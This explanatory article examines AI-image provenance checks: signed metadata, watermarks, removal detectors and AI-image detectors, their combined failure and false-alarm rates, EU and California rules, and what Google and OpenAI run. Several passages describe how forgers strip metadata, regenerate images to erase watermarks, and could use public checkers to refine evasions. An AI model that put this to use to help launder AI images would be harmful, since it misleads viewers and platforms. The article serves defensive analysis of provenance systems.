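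Checking software confirms that the signature is valid, that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, and that the hash still matches the image. A valid result shows that nobody has changed the image since it was signed, but not that the manifest is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which a forger strips the metadata and watermark from an AI image, then signs a screen capture of it with a stolen certificate, describing it as a camera photograph. Until somebody reports the theft, the forgery can pass the check. A platform that stops at the first valid result would never run a removal detector on the forgery.

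Metadata is also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. A file that has lost its manifest looks the same as one that never had a manifest.

### What each layer can prove

| Layer | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open | Who can run it |
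|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The image has not changed since a named party signed it | Nobody signed it, or the metadata was lost | Anyone, because the standard is public |
| Watermark | A participating company's tool probably made or edited it | It never had that watermark, or the watermark was lost | The key holder, and anyone the key holder allows to submit files |
| Removal detector | It resembles the output of known removal methods | The method may be unfamiliar, or its trace too weak | Anyone with the trained classifier |
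| AI-image detector | It resembles the output of known image generators | The generator may be unfamiliar, or its trace too weak | Anyone with the trained classifier |

Only signed metadata identifies the signer and lets anyone confirm that the image is unchanged. A watermark can identify a company or model, but it is designed to survive many edits, so finding one doesn't show that the image is unedited. The two statistical detectors give only a degree of resemblance.

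Young and colleagues studied how to combine metadata, watermarks and fingerprinting. A fingerprint is a compact description of how an image looks, which a company stores in a database and compares with later copies. They found 60 possible combinations of results, of which 20 gave high confidence in the image's origin.

Those 20 combinations cover two situations. In one, the file still has a valid manifest. In the other, the manifest is missing, but the watermark contains a reference number for a stored copy whose hash matches the image. The watermark can therefore restore lost metadata as long as the image is unchanged. If a platform has recompressed the image, the hash no longer matches, and Young and colleagues advise against showing the result to the public. Their standard is much stricter than that of Google's and OpenAI's checking services, which report a watermark even when there is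 no metadata.

### One image, three histories

Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to make a picture of a flooded railway station. OpenAI adds C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT. The table shows what a platform might find if the user posts the picture unchanged, if another website strips its metadata first, or if someone regenerates the picture to remove the watermark.

| Layer | Posted unchanged | Metadata stripped | Regenerated |
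|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Valid, with OpenAI as the signer | Missing | Missing |
| Watermark | Detected | Detected | Often not detected |
| Removal detector | Should not flag it | Should not flag it | Flags 25–99% of such pictures |
| AI-image detector | Likely to flag it | Likely to flag it | May flag it |

When the picture arrives unchanged, the metadata settles where it came from, and the statistical detectors add little.

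If another website strips the metadata from an OpenAI image, the watermark still links the image to OpenAI. Because OpenAI adds both, a watermark without metadata also shows that the metadata has been lost. The two work somewhat like the music industry's paired marks, with the metadata as the fragile one. But websites often discard metadata automatically, so its absence is almost no evidence that someone removed it deliberately.

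Regeneration may remove both signals. The range in the table is for a 0.1% false-positive rate and covers regeneration methods that Goonatilake and Ateniese, and Evennou and Kijak, used to train their detectors. A method the detectors weren't trained on could evade them more often. The AI-image detector may still flag the picture as generated, but the traces it finds could come from the generator that rebuilt the picture instead of the one that first made it.

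A stored fingerprint might also help, because regeneration mostly preserves the composition. Young and colleagues give a fingerprint match the lowest level of confidence because different pictures can have similar fingerprints, so a person should compare the pictures. Still, an investigator could use the match to find the original record, which neither statistical detector can provide.

### Why several layers fail together

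Multiplying the layers' failure rates makes the system look safer than it is. Suppose metadata is missing from half of all circulating copies of AI images, and the watermark is unreadable in 1%. If the two failures were independent, both signals would be missing from only one copy in 200.

Regeneration software saves a new file without the original manifest and replaces the detail that held the robust watermark. Pasting the old manifest into the new file wouldn't restore the proof of origin, because the manifest's hash wouldn't match the new content. Regeneration would probably also destroy any fragile watermark. If a method defeats the robust watermark 90% of the time, about 90% of its outputs would therefore lack all three signals.

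The two remaining detectors are statistical and may also fail together. Google offers businesses a content-detection service that looks for pixel-level artifacts, noise patterns and spectral anomalies, according to InfoQ (2026). Removal detectors use much the same kinds of evidence. Compression that destroys fine detail could weaken both, and an attacker who learns to imitate camera noise might evade both.

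AI-image detectors can fail when someone deliberately tries to fool them. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's detectors could reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research in which deliberate attacks reduced some deepfake detectors' success rates to below 30%. A forger who has removed a watermark may well try to fool the AI-image detector too.

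### How false alarms add up

Signed metadata produces almost no false alarms by chance, because nobody can feasibly guess a valid signature. A watermark verifier can also have a very low false-positive rate. The statistical detectors make far more errors, and the overall error rate depends on how a platform combines the checks.

Suppose a platform uses a removal detector and an AI-image detector. Among genuine photographs without metadata or watermarks, the removal detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 and the AI-image detector wrongly flags one in 100. Among regenerated AI images, the removal detector catches 82% and the AI-image detector catches 90%. The table shows the results if the detectors' errors are independent. These rates are hypothetical, though 82% is close to the rate for Goonatilake and Ateniese's pooled detector.

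| Rule for flagging a picture | Genuine photographs flagged, per million | Regenerated pictures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Removal detector flags it | 1,000 | 82% |
| AI-image detector flags it | 10,000 | 90% |
| Either detector flags it | 10,990 | 98% |
| Both detectors flag it | 10 | 74% |

Requiring both detectors to agree works very well only if their errors are independent. If every photograph that misleads the removal detector also misleads the AI-image detector, the platform would wrongly flag 1,000 photographs per million instead of 10. A phone that uses AI to clean up noise could plausibly cause both errors, so a platform would have to measure how often they occur together.

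Checking for metadata and watermarks first doesn't protect these photographs, because they have neither. Young and colleagues expect most files to lack usable provenance data until C2PA is more common. Some recent cameras and phones, including models from Nikon, Canon, Leica and Google, can sign photographs as they take them. A valid signature could clear a photograph before it reaches the statistical detectors, but only if the websites it passes through keep the metadata.

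### What European rules require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way so that software can detect that it is AI-generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. The European Commission says the duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, while the law firm Philip Lee gave 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marking.

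Independent experts wrote a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign it have to justify their own methods to national authorities. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral (European Commission, 2026).

The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) states that, in most cases, no single marking technique yet meets all four legal requirements. Signatories must therefore mark images, audio and video in at least two layers, with digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, because it can't carry metadata, and very short text is exempt. Companies may also keep fingerprints or logs of their output, but these are not enough by themselves. The code does not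 name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, interprets the code's passage on richer metadata as referring to it.

The code addresses removal in several ways:

- Signatories must try to preserve metadata on files that users put into their systems, and must prohibit users from intentionally removing or tampering with it. Providers of open-source models need only describe this as good practice.
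- They may not offer or promote tools whose purpose is to circumvent the markings.
- They must test their systems against removal and regeneration, and measure whether their checks can recognise a mark that someone has tampered with.

These rules leave the second and third histories possible. The code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. Its ban on circumvention tools depends on the tool's purpose, so it might not cover a general image generator that somebody uses to remove a watermark, as Evennou and Kijak did with FLUX.1. The code also judges the quality of all the marking techniques together and sets no minimum detection rate after an attack. A combined score based mostly on ordinary copies could be high even if regeneration usually defeated every mark.

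Starting in January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act will require large online platforms to retain provenance data where technically feasible, according to a January 2026 description by Young and colleagues. That would help in the second history, but regeneration would still erase both signals.

Under the code, companies may also choose to use forensic statistical methods to recognise content from their own systems after someone has stripped the marks. Bontcheva and colleagues write that such methods were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the legal requirements, and they allow companies to restrict the results to verified experts. A removal detector alone wouldn't satisfy even this optional provision, since it can't identify which system made a picture.

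### What companies run

OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to images in 2024 and SynthID in May 2026. It extended SynthID to supported audio in July and announced in October that it was expanding its provenance work to text in the EU. Its public checker looks for both signals in images, audio files and PDFs. If the checker finds neither, OpenAI draws no definite conclusion about whether its tools made the file.

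Google uses the same combination. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company expanded SynthID and C2PA checks across Search, Gemini, Chrome, Pixel and Cloud in May 2026. Google's public SynthID website checks for the watermark, and its content-detection service for businesses provides a version of the AI-image layer.

No company appears to publicly run a detector for watermark removal. The checking services that Google and OpenAI describe do not report traces of removal, and the European code does not require them to. Platforms might use such detectors privately, but there is no public evidence of how well they work outside research collections.

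### The case for adding a removal detector

A platform can add a removal detector to its checks for any watermark, including one whose workings are secret, without changing the watermark. Evennou and Kijak compare this with adversarial training, in which a company retrains its watermark to withstand known attacks. Only the watermark's owner can do that, and a stronger watermark may alter the picture more. Evennou and Kijak regard the two defences as complementary, since a removal detector can catch attacks that get past a stronger watermark.

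A removal detector could discourage removal, because an attacker would have to defeat the verifier without leaving a trace that the platform recognises. It is unclear how much this adds to an AI-image detector, which might already flag many regenerated pictures. A removal detector probably adds more against methods such as UnMarker, which alter pixels without rebuilding the picture. Published detection rates don't show how many images altered by removal tools it would catch that an AI-image detector would miss.

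### False accusations

The strongest objection is that a platform could accuse innocent people. When few uploads have been through a removal method, most flags can be wrong even if the detector rarely makes mistakes. Even a correct flag doesn't prove that the picture ever had a watermark, because a removal method can be run on a picture without one.

People could also use a removal detector to discredit genuine photographs. They could run a genuine photograph through removal software, circulate the result and cite the detector's flag as evidence that the photograph was originally an AI image. Young and colleagues describe a similar attack on existing checks, in which someone makes a trivial change to a real photograph with an AI tool, the tool correctly marks the result, and a careless checking service labels the whole picture as AI-generated.

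A platform can use removal flags without publishing them or punishing anyone because of them. Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and giving weaker signals to forensic investigators. An investigator could treat a removal flag as a reason to look for the original file. Keeping flags private would prevent many false accusations, but it would lose much of the benefit, because most viewers would never learn that a picture was suspicious.

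For the trivial edit, Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers where the image was edited and, if possible, the original. A removal detector that returns only one score for the whole picture can't do either, so the photographer would need to produce the original, preferably with a valid signature.

### Upkeep

A removal detector also needs continual maintenance, because it could miss new removal methods and wrongly flag images processed by new photo software. Young and colleagues make the same point about AI-image detectors, which they describe as being in a constant race with generators.

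Training a detector can take little computing power. Evennou and Kijak trained theirs on one graphics processor, using a small network and about 80,000 images. It is harder to obtain outputs from removal methods that attackers keep private, and to keep a collection of clean images up to date with what people upload.

Every detector update may also change the verdict on a picture the platform has already checked. The European code requires checking services to provide signed, timestamped results on request, with a hash of the file. A platform could do the same for removal flags and record which version of the detector produced each one. Someone contesting a decision could then find out which version produced it.

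### Whether publishing the detector helps attackers

If a removal detector is published or offered as a public service, attackers could use it to revise images until they pass. For the same reason, Young and colleagues recommend giving AI-image detectors only to trusted partners, through a service that limits queries and returns a label without a confidence score.

They also report that training an AI-image detector on attacked images reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 41% to 2%. The attackers in that test had no inside access. Retraining also helped Goonatilake and Ateniese's detector for CtrlRegen+ resist further attacks.

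Watermark verifiers have the same problem, and companies have less freedom to keep them private. The European code requires free public checks for most images that the public may see. It encourages rate limits on queries, but also requires unlimited free access for groups including the media, researchers and civil society organisations. Young and colleagues warn that public watermark checks first need extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys.

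A platform could partly offset the risk of a public watermark checker by keeping its removal detector private. An attacker could use the public website to confirm that the watermark was gone but would not learn whether the picture still had a removal trace. The platform would also have to avoid revealing the detector's results in other ways. If it deleted every flagged picture within seconds, for example, an attacker could tell which pictures had been flagged.

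Keeping a detector secret also hurts honest users, because outsiders can't test it. A platform could instead let independent researchers measure the detector's error rates on ordinary photographs, AI edits and removal outputs, and publish the results without releasing the detector. The test should include pictures compressed by the platform, because UnMarker's trace was hardest to detect after such compression.
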